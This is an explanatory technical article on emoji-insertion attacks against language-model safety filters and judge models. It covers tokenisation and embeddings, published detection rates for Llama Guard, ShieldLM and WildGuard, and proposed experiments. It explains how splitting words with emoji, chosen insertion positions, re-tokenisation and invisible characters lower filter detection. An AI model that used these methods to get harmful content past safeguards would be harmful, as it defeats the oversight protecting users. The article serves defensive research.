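# Emoji insertion as a way past AI safety filters: effects on tokens, embeddings and judge models, and the defences

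## How models and safety filters read text that contains emoji

Emoji insertion means placing emoji inside or between the words of a text that a language model will process. A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It processes text as numbered fragments called tokens, and an emoji in an unusual place changes where those fragments begin and end. Developers also use language models as safety filters to catch harmful requests and answers, and some of these filters miss harmful content when it contains emoji. Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025), in *Emoji Attack*, measured this in models that check answers. Cui, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *When 😊 Turns Hostile*, measured a related effect in the chat models that write the answers. Most published tests used models from 2023 to early 2025. Developers have released several generations since,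 so the figures may not hold for current models.

### Emoji as text

An emoji looks like a picture, but what travels from one phone to another is nearly always a number. Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses for text, assigns a number called a code point to every character, whether a letter, a comma or a smiling face. People write code points as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. The picture comes from the font on the receiving device, which is why the same emoji looks different on different phones. (Some applications do insert small images instead. A text tokeniser never receives those as characters, and they play no part here.)

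Software stores and sends each code point as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The usual scheme, UTF-8, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Greek or Russian letter, three for most Chinese characters and four for any code point above U+FFFF, a range that includes most emoji. The smiling face with sunglasses is a single code point, U+1F60E, which UTF-8 encodes as the four bytes 240, 159, 152 and 142.

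Many emoji consist of several code points in a row. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2025), the technical standard for emoji, defines the permitted combinations. A skin-tone modifier follows a hand or a person. A pair of special letters makes a flag. An invisible character called the zero-width joiner, U+200D, indicates that its neighbours should be drawn as one picture. Variation selectors are also invisible. U+FE0F indicates that the character before it should appear in its colourful version, and U+FE0E indicates the plain one.

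| Emoji | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling face with sunglasses | U+1F60E | 4 |
| Pencil, in colour | U+270F U+FE0F | 6 |
| Victory hand, medium-light skin tone | U+270C U+1F3FC | 7 |
| Flag of Canada | U+1F1E8 U+1F1E6 | 8 |
| Man detective | U+1F575 U+FE0F U+200D U+2642 U+FE0F | 16 |

The man detective emoji appears as one picture, and a text editor should treat it as one unit when the user moves the cursor or deletes. It consists of five code points, three of them invisible. If the font has no picture for the combination, the user sees a detective and a male sign side by side. The language model receives the same five code points in either case.

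Cui and colleagues report that there were 3,790 emoji in September 2024, and Emojipedia expected the next batch to bring the total to 3,972 (*What's New On World Emoji Day 2026*, 2026).

Emoji are easy to confuse with emoticons, which are faces typed with ordinary punctuation, such as ;-). The Unicode Consortium notes that some people use "emoticon" for both. *False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding assistant to delete a temporary directory and ends the message with a friendly tilde. The tilde stands for the user's home directory in a command line, and the assistant deletes that instead. Across 3,757 coding tasks designed to prompt this kind of mistake, six models misread the emoticon in 38.6% of cases on average. These requests are innocent, and the models misread them because the symbol has two meanings. Emoji have their own code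 points, which no programming language uses for its operators, and the problem they pose starts with how software splits text into tokens.

### From characters to tokens

A language model receives text as a series of numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A short, common word is usually one token, while a longer or rarer word may be several. Wei and colleagues give the example of "airport", which a tokeniser may cut into "air" and "port".

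Most tokenisers of this kind build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Their procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol and adds that symbol to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps for a chosen number of merges, which is the procedure's only setting.

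Suppose the text contains "rain" six times, "train" four times, "trail" three times and "air" twice. The most frequent pair of neighbours is "a" and "i", with 15 occurrences, so "ai" becomes a symbol. Now "r" followed by "ai" is the most frequent pair, with 13, and "rai" joins the vocabulary. Then "rai" followed by "n", with 10, produces "rain". If the procedure stops there, the vocabulary has nine entries: six letters and three merges. (The published method also marks the ends of words, which this example leaves out.) The tokeniser now cuts the four words like this:

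| Word | Occurrences | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 6 | rain |
| train | 4 | t, rain |
| trail | 3 | t, rai, l |
| air | 2 | ai, r |

Frequency decides everything here. "Rai" means nothing in English and gets an entry anyway, and "air", a perfectly good word, does not.

Many later tokenisers, including those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, start from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters, so they can encode any text, including characters newer than the tokeniser. *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) presented nine new emoji characters in September 2026, including a lighthouse. A tokeniser from 2024 has no entry for the lighthouse but can still encode it from its four bytes.

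A tokeniser merges all of an emoji's bytes into one token if the emoji appears often enough in its training text, but this is rare. Cui and colleagues ran 1,393 emoji, each a single code point, through the tokenisers of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and over 97% came out as more than one token. That leaves at most about 40 with a token to themselves. In one of their examples, Llama 3's tokeniser splits the microbe emoji, whose bytes are 240, 159, 166 and 160, into three tokens, one for the pair 240 and 159 and one for each remaining byte. The English word "microbe" becomes "micro" and "be", neither of which corresponds to any of the emoji's tokens.

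Cui and colleagues infer that emoji are rare in the text from which models learn, which seems plausible. They also found that only 398 of roughly 100,000 documents from C4, a large public collection of web pages, contained any of the 61 emoji they searched for. This evidence is indirect, because neither OpenAI nor Meta has published the text it used to build its tokeniser. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, enough to hold every emoji several times over, so lack of room does not explain why some are missing.

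The 97% figure also excludes longer emoji sequences. The man detective emoji, for example, contains a joiner and two variation selectors, so it will normally take even more tokens.

### From tokens to embeddings

Token numbers are only labels, so tokens with consecutive numbers, such as 1395 and 1396, aren't necessarily related. The model uses each number to look up a row in a table. This row is the token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. In the smaller version of Llama 3, each list has 4,096 numbers. Training sets these values, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings.

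Older translation systems kept one embedding row for each whole word. *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017) explains that these systems struggled to learn good rows for rare words because there were too few examples. Splitting words into pieces addressed this by letting a rare word use the rows of its more common parts.

The lookup does not depend on context, so the fire emoji gets the same row or rows in a message about a wonderful party as in one about a burning building. Each layer of the model then uses a mechanism called attention to mix information from other tokens into every token's embedding. After a few dozen layers, the fire emoji has a different embedding in each message, which researchers call a contextual embedding. A modern safety model bases its verdict on contextual embeddings rather than on a list of forbidden words.

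When a tokeniser splits an emoji into several tokens, the model's layers have to combine them to identify the emoji. Most emoji begin with the same two bytes, 240 and 159. Where the tokeniser has merged these into one token, that token has the same embedding whether the emoji is a microbe or a lighthouse, so the model needs the tokens that follow to tell them apart. How well it does this depends on how many examples of the emoji its training data contained, which may be very few for a rare emoji.

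To compare two embeddings, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers u and v, they multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 because they point in the same direction and differ only in length. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, it is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Some models condense a whole passage into a single embedding, so the cosine similarity between the original and edited versions can measure how far an edit has moved the passage. A low similarity shows that the embedding has moved, but finding out whether a filter then changes its verdict requires a separate test.

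### Where the filters sit

In a chat service with a full set of safeguards, text passes through three models. The first is an input filter, often a guardrail classifier, which is a smaller model that labels the user's input as an attack or as benign. Input that gets through goes to the target model, the chat model that answers the user. The target model is also a safeguard, because its developers have trained it to refuse harmful requests. An input that gets it to produce harmful content anyway is called a jailbreak. Finally, a judge model, a language model that decides whether a text is harmful, checks the answer. In Wei and colleagues' description, the service releases the answer if the judge returns 0 and sends a stock refusal if it returns 1.

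Some judges return a score instead, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Wei and colleagues used several commercial models as judges, asked each for a score from 1 to 10, and counted 5 or more as unsafe.

Few experiments cover the whole chain of input filter, target model and judge. Wei and colleagues describe a target model and a judge, with no input filter. Cui and colleagues test target models on their own and use a judge model only afterwards, to grade the answers for harm. If emoji can mislead a judge that guards a service, they might also mislead one that grades an experiment, at least when the answers themselves contain emoji.

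The models in the chain may use different tokenisers. Meta built its judge model Llama Guard on Llama 2 and the successor, Llama Guard 2, on Llama 3, and these two families split text into tokens differently. An emoji that is one token for the target model may be four for the judge.

The failure rate of one stage can differ greatly from that of the whole service. In an invented example, an input filter lets through 20% of harmful requests, the target model answers 30% of those, and a judge model misses half of the harmful answers. If the three fail independently, 3% of harmful requests lead to a harmful answer reaching the user. In practice, the same odd text may confuse more than one stage, so their failures are probably not independent, and the true figure would then be higher.

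### Four different uses of emoji

Reports on "emoji attacks" often treat four different techniques as one. Each changes the text in a different way and affects a different part of the processing chain.

| Use of the emoji | Harmless example | What changes | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a word | air🙂port | The letters of the word fall into different tokens | Judge model; also input filters |
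| Standing beside unchanged words | 🎮 Find the airport on the map | The words keep their tokens but have a new context | Mainly the target model |
| Replacing a word | My ✈️ leaves at noon | The word is gone, and only the emoji carries its meaning | Mainly the target model |
| Carrying invisible characters | 🙂 followed by characters that no screen shows | The text contains more than a human reader can see | Input filter and target model |

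Most of the work by Wei and colleagues is about splitting words. They argue that a judge model's verdict can change merely because a word is split into different tokens, an effect they call token segmentation bias. A space in the middle of a word splits it just as well, so an experiment has to distinguish the effect of the emoji itself from the effect of inserting any separator.

People put emoji beside unchanged words every day, so a filter that treated this as suspicious would flag too much ordinary text to be useful. Cui and colleagues focus on the case where a decorative emoji makes a serious request look like a game. The words keep their usual tokens, so any change in the model's behaviour must come from the emoji's meaning or associations, not from how the text is segmented.

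When an emoji replaces a word, the target model has to infer the word from the emoji and the surrounding sentence. This is more like writing in a code or a less common language than like breaking up a word. Cui and colleagues mostly combine replacement with decoration in the same request, but they also ran tests with one of the two removed, so the two can be judged separately.

Attacks that use invisible characters hardly involve the emoji itself. Variation selectors have a proper use, as in the coloured pencil emoji, but a long run of them can also follow a single smiley. The Unicode Consortium's announcement of version 18.0 warns that attackers can use such runs against AI applications, and recommends ways to make improper ones visible. A program that cleans the text before a filter reads it can deal with this hidden content, but the same methods would not work on a visible emoji in the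 middle of a word.

A single text can combine these uses. A chat model may put some emoji inside the words of its answer and others between them. If a judge model then fails to flag the answer, the verdict alone is not enough to tell which emoji were responsible.

### The measures, and a warning about percentages

The main measure for judge models is the unsafe prediction ratio, which is the share of presumed harmful texts that the judge labels unsafe. If a judge flags 80 out of 100 such texts, its ratio is 80%. A lower ratio means the judge misses more. If some of the texts are actually harmless, the ratio still penalizes the judge for correctly letting them pass. The ratio also doesn't measure false alarms, so a judge that labelled every text unsafe would score 100%.

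When a judge model gives scores, the cut-off for "unsafe" hides part of the effect of emoji. Suppose scores of 5 and above on a ten-point scale count as unsafe. If emoji lower a harmful answer's score from 9 to 5, the share of answers judged unsafe does not change, but a drop from 5 to 4 means the judge no longer flags the answer.

Cui and colleagues, who study the target model, use a scoring model to rate each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). For each chat model, they report a harm score, which is the average rating of its answers, and a harmfulness ratio, which is the share of its answers rated 5. A model with a higher harm score can have a lower harmfulness ratio. For example, ten answers rated 4 give a harm score of 4 and a ratio of zero, while five answers rated 5 and five rated 1 give a harm score of 3 and a ratio of 50%.

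Many other papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful, but studies define success differently. One common rule counts an attempt as successful if the answer contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. A stricter rule requires a scoring model to rate the answer as seriously harmful. If a chat model responds to a harmful request with a harmless paragraph about something else, the attack succeeds under the first rule but not the second. A success rate of 60% in one paper and 30% in another may therefore describe the same behaviour.

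Wei and colleagues report a 12% reduction in the unsafe prediction ratio in their test of ten judge models. This is a fall of 12 percentage points, from an average of 62.4% to 50.4%, or about 19% in relative terms. The share of texts the judges missed rose from 37.6% to 49.6%, a relative increase of almost a third.

Cui and colleagues write that in a pilot experiment, GPT-4o's ratio of toxic answers was nearly 50% higher for requests with emoji than for plain ones. They almost certainly mean percentage points, because GPT-4o's harmfulness ratio for plain requests was zero in their main experiment, and a 50% relative increase from zero would still be zero.

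## What happens to tokens and embeddings when a word is split

Byte-pair encoding can only merge symbols that stand next to each other, so an emoji inside a word blocks some of the merges that the word would normally go through. A toy tokeniser with four merges is small enough to follow by hand. In order, it joins l and o into "lo", lo and w into "low", e and r into "er", and low and er into "lower". To encode a new text, a tokeniser of this kind starts from the smallest units and applies its merges in the order in which it learned them, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). Here is the word "lower" going through the four merges, once intact and once with a smiley after "lo":

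| Merge | lower | lo🙂wer |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | l, o, w, e, r | l, o, 🙂, w, e, r |
| l + o | lo, w, e, r | lo, 🙂, w, e, r |
| lo + w | low, e, r | lo, 🙂, w, e, r |
| e + r | low, er | lo, 🙂, w, er |
| low + er | lower | lo, 🙂, w, er |

The intact word ends up as one token. With the smiley inside, the text comes out as "lo", the emoji, "w" and "er". The second merge fails because "lo" and "w" are no longer neighbours, and the fourth then has no "low" to work with. All five letters are still there in the same order, and a person reads the word without trouble, but the model never looks up the row for "lower". (The toy counts the smiley as one token. Most real emoji take several, so the true sequence would usually be longer.)

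How much changes depends on where the emoji splits the word. A smiley between "low" and "er" would prevent only the toy tokeniser's last merge. If a tokeniser already splits "airport" into "air" and "port", an emoji between them adds tokens without necessarily changing those two.

### An emoji between words

Most tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "lower" with a space in front and "lower" without one are separate entries in the vocabulary, each with its own number and its own row in the embedding table. We can show this by giving the toy tokeniser a fifth merge, which joins a space to "lower".

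In both "the lower shelf" and "the 🙂 lower shelf", "lower" has a space before it and becomes the same token, which includes the space. In "the 🙂lower shelf", the space is missing. The fourth merge still produces "lower", but the fifth has no space to join to it, so the model receives a different token for the same five letters. This may matter little for a common word, since both forms probably appeared many times in the training data. A rarer word may have no vocabulary entry without the space, in which case the tokenizer splits it into several tokens.

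Zheng and colleagues explain that byte-pair tokens do not cross white space, so a word with spaces around it always gets the same tokens. An emoji separated from the neighbouring words by spaces therefore leaves their tokens unchanged and can influence the model only through attention.

In Llama models and most other chat models, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. An emoji placed before a word can therefore change the word's contextual embedding, but one placed after it cannot. An emoji after the word can still affect everything that comes later, including the point at the end of the text where a judge model produces its verdict.

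Wei and colleagues report a small result consistent with this. They added an emoji after each offensive phrase in a set and recorded the probability that Llama Guard assigned to "unsafe". A smiley tended to lower the probability, and a rude gesture tended to raise it. The words were whole in both cases, so splitting cannot explain the difference. When a smiley is placed inside a word, part of the effect may therefore come from the smiley itself rather than from the split.

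### Measuring the shift

Splitting a word replaces one row of the embedding table with several. Comparing the row for "lower" with the row for "lo" reveals little, because "lo" also begins "lobster". Researchers therefore compare embeddings at a later stage. They either compare single embeddings of the whole text before and after the edit, or compare the intact word's embedding with the contextual embedding at the broken word's last piece, after the model's layers have been able to combine information from the earlier pieces.

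Either way the usual measure is cosine similarity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phrase has the embedding (3, 4). An edit that moves it to (4, 3) gives the similarity of 0.96 already worked out above. An edit that moves it to (5, 0) gives a lower one:

(3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.60

All of these lists have length 5, so they differ only in direction. The angle between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is about 16 degrees, and the angle between (3, 4) and (5, 0) is about 53 degrees.

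Whether a filter catches an edited text depends on whether the edit moves the embedding across the judge's boundary, and cosine similarity contains no information about where that boundary lies. A similarity of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that the filter will probably miss the text, and 0.96 doesn't mean that it will probably catch it. If a judge labels a text unsafe when the second number in its embedding is above 3.5, the original phrase (3, 4) is unsafe. An edit to (4, 3) makes it safe at a similarity of 0.96, while an edit to (0, 5) leaves it unsafe, although the similarity is only 0.80. There is also no general scale for what counts as a low similarity. Some models give nearly all texts similar embeddings, and for them 0.9 may be a large shift.

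### The test on 402 phrases

Wei and colleagues define token segmentation bias as the unintended change in how a model processes text when a tokeniser produces pieces whose embeddings are distributed differently from those of the original tokens. This definition of the effect includes a cause, the difference in embeddings. Their first experiment simply measures whether splitting words changes a judge model's verdict, and the term is clearer if it refers only to that change.

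The experiment used 402 offensive phrases from a public list of obscene words. Most were two or three words long, and they included vulgar slang, sexual references, insults and mentions of illegal activities. The researchers presented each phrase twice without emoji, once intact and once with a space at the midpoint of its words. Four openly available judge models labelled the results: Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2, ShieldLM and WildGuard.

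On average, the share of phrases labelled unsafe fell by 12%. Wei and colleagues don't specify whether this is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points, but it is probably the latter, because elsewhere in the paper they use "12%" for a fall of 12 points. If so, the average judge labelled about 48 fewer of the 402 phrases unsafe after the split. For a sample of this size, a cautious estimate of the margin of error for one judge is about seven points, so an average fall of 12 points is unlikely to be due to the choice of phrases.

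The effect looks real, and inserting spaces is enough to produce it. In longer harmful texts, though, the same researchers found that emoji lowered detection by the open judges more than spaces did.

Inserting a space changes the text as well as the tokens. Splitting "carpet" at the midpoint gives "car pet", two ordinary words unrelated to floors, so a judge that no longer connects the phrase with carpets has arguably interpreted it correctly. Many midpoint splits instead produce gibberish, which is a different problem. The 402-phrase test cannot distinguish a judge that has trouble with unfamiliar tokens from one that responds to a phrase that has become less clear.

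Short phrases are also the hardest case for a judge. When both words of a two-word insult are split, the judge has no surrounding text from which to infer the meaning. A harmful answer of several hundred words repeats itself, and its unsplit words carry much of the content. The size of the effect on these short phrases is therefore a poor guide to the effect on longer texts, which also differ in other ways, such as the number of splits.

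The experiment also doesn't include harmless phrases with the same spaces in them, so there is no way to tell whether split words make a judge more lenient or more erratic. If splitting harmless phrases also made the judge flag them, "erratic" would be the better description, and the remedy might be different.

### The case for embeddings as the cause

Wei and colleagues argue that the judge misses these phrases because splitting a word shifts its embeddings, so the pieces no longer have the features by which the judge recognised the harm. They support this explanation with two observations about Llama Guard.

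Lower cosine similarity between the original and split versions was correlated with a lower probability of "unsafe" from Llama Guard.

The other concerns attention in a single threatening phrase that contains the word "airport". The intact word consists of the tokens "air" and "port". The split version includes the tokens "ir" and "p", and the attention weights between these were higher than between the corresponding intact tokens. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the embedding space has changed, which "could weaken the association of the model with harmful signals".

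A weakness of the correlation is that the similarities came from gtr-t5-xl, a separate encoder built for search, rather than from Llama Guard. gtr-t5-xl condenses a text into one embedding and has its own tokeniser, so a word with a space inserted in the middle may split differently in the two models. Its attention also runs in both directions, whereas Llama Guard's runs in one. The plot therefore relates how far a split moves a text's embedding in one model to how another model classifies that text.

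A stand-in of this kind can be reasonable if different models respond to damaged text in much the same way. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that this depends on the type of damage. When whole words were dropped, models with very different designs got worse along nearly the same curve, but when single characters were changed, the models diverged. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenisation, since changing one character forces the tokeniser to split the surrounding word afresh. A short course of contrastive training, which teaches a model to place related texts close together, brought eight encoders back onto a common curve. Search encoders usually have such training, but judge models built on chat models usually do not. An added space is a character-level edit, so one model's response to it is a poor predictor of another's.

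Even if the similarities had come from Llama Guard itself, the correlation could have another source. Rare slang, for example, may be both easy to garble in the encoder and hard for the judge to recognise even unsplit. Such phrases would have a low similarity and a low unsafe probability, but the split would not have caused the low probability. A better comparison would use the fall in each phrase's unsafe probability rather than the probability after the split.

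The same paper offers somewhat stronger evidence. When Wei and colleagues also used the encoder's similarities to choose where to split the words, the judges' detection rate fell by a further 4%. This is more than a correlation, because the researchers changed how they chose the splits and detection fell as predicted. The result suggests that the encoder captures something relevant to the judges, but it is still unclear what. A split that moves the encoder's embedding a long way may also leave more pieces, or more obscure ones, which could make detection harder for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

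Other papers have since repeated the embedding explanation. *SelfGrader* (2026), which introduces a jailbreak detector, presents it as established that emoji disrupt the tokens, then the embeddings, and finally the verdict. Its emoji test measures detection, not embeddings. Emoji made harmful answers slightly easier for the new detector to catch, so if emoji do shift the embeddings, the shift evidently doesn't have to favour the attacker.

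### How models put broken words back together

Splitting a word does not simply destroy its meaning for a model. Chat models would be nearly useless if it did, because their tokenisers split words all the time. Research on the inner workings of language models explains in fair detail how they handle split words, a process called detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites an early example in which researchers found neurons that responded to the whole word "Libertarian" after a tokeniser had cut it into "Libert" and "arian".

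Attention in these models only covers the current token and earlier ones, so the model can't combine all the pieces of a word until it reaches the last piece. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model recovers the whole word there. They took words that Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, normally receives as one token and split them into two to five pieces, placed after a hundred tokens of ordinary context. "Cats", for instance, became "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which entry in the model's vocabulary was closest to the embedding of the last piece. By the middle of the network, the closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time. For 93.2% of the words, this happened in at least one layer.

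This matters for the judge experiment because Meta built Llama Guard on Llama 2. The base model, at least, can usually recover a word from unfamiliar tokens.

The model has more trouble when the characters change too. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with typos, swapping two letters of each word, deleting one or adding one. The model recovered only 66% of the original words in at least one layer, and about 40% in the best single layer. A space or an emoji in the middle of a word is more like a typo than like splitting "cats" into "ca" and "ts", because it adds a character that doesn't belong there. Neither test used emoji, so the comparison only suggests that the altered text is a larger part of the problem than the altered tokens.

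The same study also casts doubt on the attention example. Kaplan and colleagues found that in the first two or three layers, the last piece of a two-token word attends much more to the piece before it than a one-token word does to the token before it, which is how the model combines the pieces. The raised attention between "ir" and "p" in Llama Guard could therefore mean that the model is putting the word back together, and it is weak evidence of whether the model succeeded.

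*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) tested how well Llama 2 7B recovers a word that has been split into two tokens. Near the end of the network, it compared the embedding at the last piece with that of the intact word, using cosine similarity. The similarity was 0.94 for "folder" split after "fo", but only 0.51 for "food" split at the same place. Similarity also predicted whether the split changed the model's top guess for the next token. That guess was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time among the fifth of words with the highest similarities, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

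The splits that cause failures aren't always the ones a person would expect. When "advanced" is split after "ad", the model still predicts continuations such as "technology". Splitting off only the final "d" looks like a much smaller change, but the model then predicts "raft", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word.

Evidence is divided on whether context helps a model recover the word in such cases. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that recovery of scrambled words weakened as the scrambling increased, and that the surrounding text made very little difference. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found only slightly lower recovery when they removed the context. However, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies neurons in the middle layers that help to correct typos by using the wider text. Both findings can be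 true if a model uses context but relies mostly on the letters. A judge model reading a long answer can also use context in a simpler way, by flagging the answer based on its unaltered sentences.

### Tokens alone, with the text unchanged

Some experiments remove the ambiguity about spaces by bypassing the tokeniser and giving the model the same text as a different sequence of valid tokens. Anyone who can run a model directly can do this. The characters stay the same, so any change in behaviour must come from the tokens.

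Zheng and colleagues did this on 20 benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. With randomly chosen tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. With one token per character, the figures fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. These losses are surprisingly small for input unlike anything in the models' training. But a safety filter that lost an eighth of its accuracy would be a concern, and its errors could be distributed quite differently from errors on a mathematics test.

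In further tests, Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated oddly tokenised words 92.0% of the time. But when it had to pick the misspelt word from a pair, it was right only 55.8% of the time, barely better than chance. Each pair contained a misspelt word with normal tokens and a correctly spelt word with odd ones. So the model can recover an oddly tokenised word but often still treats it as misspelt.

This suggests another explanation for the missed phrases. A judge might reconstruct the offensive word correctly but still give a lower unsafe probability because the text looks garbled, and garbled text was rarely harmful in its training examples. Nobody seems to have tested this for judge models, but the 402-phrase results don't rule it out.

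Splitting words may also do less harm in English than in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the exercise in 27 languages. When text was split into tokens at random, Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% of its usual performance on average, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7%. Losses were larger when the pieces were smaller and in languages whose words already take many tokens, and comparatively small in English. A filter that handles split words in English could therefore do worse in German or Portuguese, although Ghosh and Jyothi tested ordinary tasks, not filters.

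Safety behaviour is also sensitive to tokenisation. Ghosh and Jyothi cite experiments by Geh and colleagues (2025), who got past chat models' safety training by re-tokenising harmful English requests without changing their text. Changing the tokens alone can therefore be enough, at least when someone searches for a tokenisation that works. The experiments do not show that an arbitrary split, such as one at the midpoint, has the same effect on a judge model.

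At the other extreme, *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports on texts with invisible characters between all the visible ones. This breaks up the tokens and fills the text with noise, yet the models still showed considerable ability to work with it. Fragmentation alone therefore does not make a text unreadable to a language model. However, judging a text's harm is a different task from answering a question about it, and a judge model close to its decision threshold on a phrase could change its verdict after a change too small to make an answer wrong.

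### An experiment that would decide the matter

Two additions to the 402-phrase test would go most of the way. The first is a fuller set of conditions, which the toy tokeniser can illustrate:

| Version of the text | Toy tokens | What differs from the intact word |
|---|---|---|
| lower | lower | Nothing |
| lower, supplied directly as three pieces | lo, w, er | The tokens |
| lo wer | lo, space, w, er | The tokens and one added space |
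| lo🙂wer | lo, 🙂, w, er | The tokens and one added emoji |
| lower 🙂 | lower, space, 🙂 | An added emoji and space, with the word intact |

A judge would be tested on every phrase in all five versions, along with an equal number of harmless phrases in the same versions. If it missed many more harmful phrases when the text was unchanged but split into three pieces, the tokens would be the cause. If detection fell only when the space was added, the altered text would be the better explanation. Comparing the space with the emoji would show what the emoji contributes beyond breaking the word, and the last row would show its effect when it breaks nothing. Results on the harmless phrases would show whether the judge had become lenient or erratic. Wei and colleagues tested their 402 phrases with the words intact, with the added space and, in Llama Guard, with an emoji after the phrase, but they did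 not test the unchanged text split into different tokens.

To show that embeddings carry the effect from the tokens to the verdict, a researcher has to change the embeddings directly, because even the full table would not show this. Busigin and Pinter demonstrate a suitable technique called activation patching. They run a model on two inputs, copy the numbers at one place inside the model from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish. In one case, they split "poor" into "po" and "or", which the model rebuilt well, and "error" into "err" and "or", which it rebuilt badly. They copied the output of the attention mechanism in the second layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run. The final embedding in the "error" run then pointed towards "poor".

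Over thousands of such pairs, the copied output closed about half the gap between failure and success. The same operation on ordinary word pairs, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed about 6%, so the result reflects the rebuilding of words and not just any transfer of information between neighbouring tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point by removing information instead of copying it. Llama 2 7B named a country's capital correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was intact and 88% when they had split it. When they deleted the updates through which the model rebuilt the name, accuracy dropped to 41%. Deleting the same number of random updates lowered it to 74%.

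To apply the procedure to a judge, a researcher would start with a phrase that the judge flags when it is intact but misses when it is split. The researcher would then run the judge on the split phrase, replacing the embedding at the last piece of each word with the embedding of the intact word. If the verdict returns to "unsafe", the damaged embedding caused the miss. If it stays "safe", the cause must be something else, perhaps the look of the text. Copying the damaged embedding into the run with the intact phrase should have the reverse effect, making the judge miss a phrase it otherwise catches. As a control, the researcher would make the same replacements at random positions elsewhere in the phrase.

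Busigin and Pinter note of their own similarity measure that an embedding can end up far from the usual one and still carry the word's meaning in another form. The main outcome would therefore have to be the judge's verdict, with embedding similarity only as a supporting measurement. Llama Guard would suit this test, because its weights are public and it is built on the model family on which both groups developed their methods. Only the companies that run the commercial judges can examine those models' internals.

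## Emoji inserted into fixed harmful texts: eight judge models compared

Wei and colleagues tested how emoji affect a judge model's verdicts by inserting emoji into existing harmful texts. Each judge read the same content with and without the emoji, so a change in its verdicts can't come from differences in what the texts describe.

The collection has 1,432 texts. Of these, 574 came from AdvBench, a public set of harmful material for testing attacks on language models. Another 110 came from LLM Self Defense, a study in which a language model checks answers for harm, and 748 came from red-teaming data, which records people's attempts to provoke a chat model into harmful answers. The texts vary in length, but the partly masked examples in the paper are short. One is an insult about disgracing a family, and another announces a podcast episode of false information but contains none of that information.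 The podcast line could reasonably be classified as harmless, so even an excellent judge model might score below 100% on this collection.

Ordinary users could not insert emoji into a chat service's answers this way, because the service passes its answers straight to the judge. The experiment measures how sensitive the judges are to the emoji. Tests on newly generated answers come closer to a real attack.

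### How much each change adds

Wei and colleagues gave the judges four versions of the texts. One was unaltered, one had words split by a space, one had emoji inside words at random positions, and one had emoji at positions that the researchers chose with the help of a separate model. These are the unsafe prediction ratios of the four openly available judges:

| Judge model | Unaltered | Words split | Emoji, random positions | Emoji, chosen positions |
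|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.3% | 64.6% | 39.0% | 35.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79.1% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 51.3% |
| ShieldLM | 78.4% | 40.0% | 9.2% | 3.0% |
| WildGuard | 93.2% | 61.2% | 60.9% | 56.4% |
| Average | 83.0% | 59.6% | 41.3% | 36.5% |

The average open judge went from missing about one text in six to missing nearly two in three. Subtracting each column from the one before it gives the number of percentage points that each change cost (this is arithmetic on the published figures):

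| Judge model | Splitting words | Emoji in place of spaces | Choosing the positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 16.7 | 25.6 | 3.9 | 46.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 6.7 | 16.5 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| ShieldLM | 38.4 | 30.8 | 6.2 | 75.4 |
| WildGuard | 32.0 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 36.8 |
| Average | 23.4 | 18.3 | 4.8 | 46.5 |

Measured in percentage points, half of the average fall in detection comes from splitting words, which needs no emoji. Using emoji accounts for about two-fifths and the choice of positions for a tenth. In relative terms, emoji had a slightly larger effect than splitting, because splitting removed 28% of the judges' initial detections and emoji then removed 31% of the remainder.

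The averages also hide large differences between judges. Replacing the spaces with emoji lowered WildGuard's score by 0.3 points, or about four texts out of 1,432, which is well within chance. A space in the middle of a word affected it as much as an emoji there. For Llama Guard, emoji lowered the score more than splitting the words did. Emoji therefore worked better than spaces against three of these four judges, but not against WildGuard.

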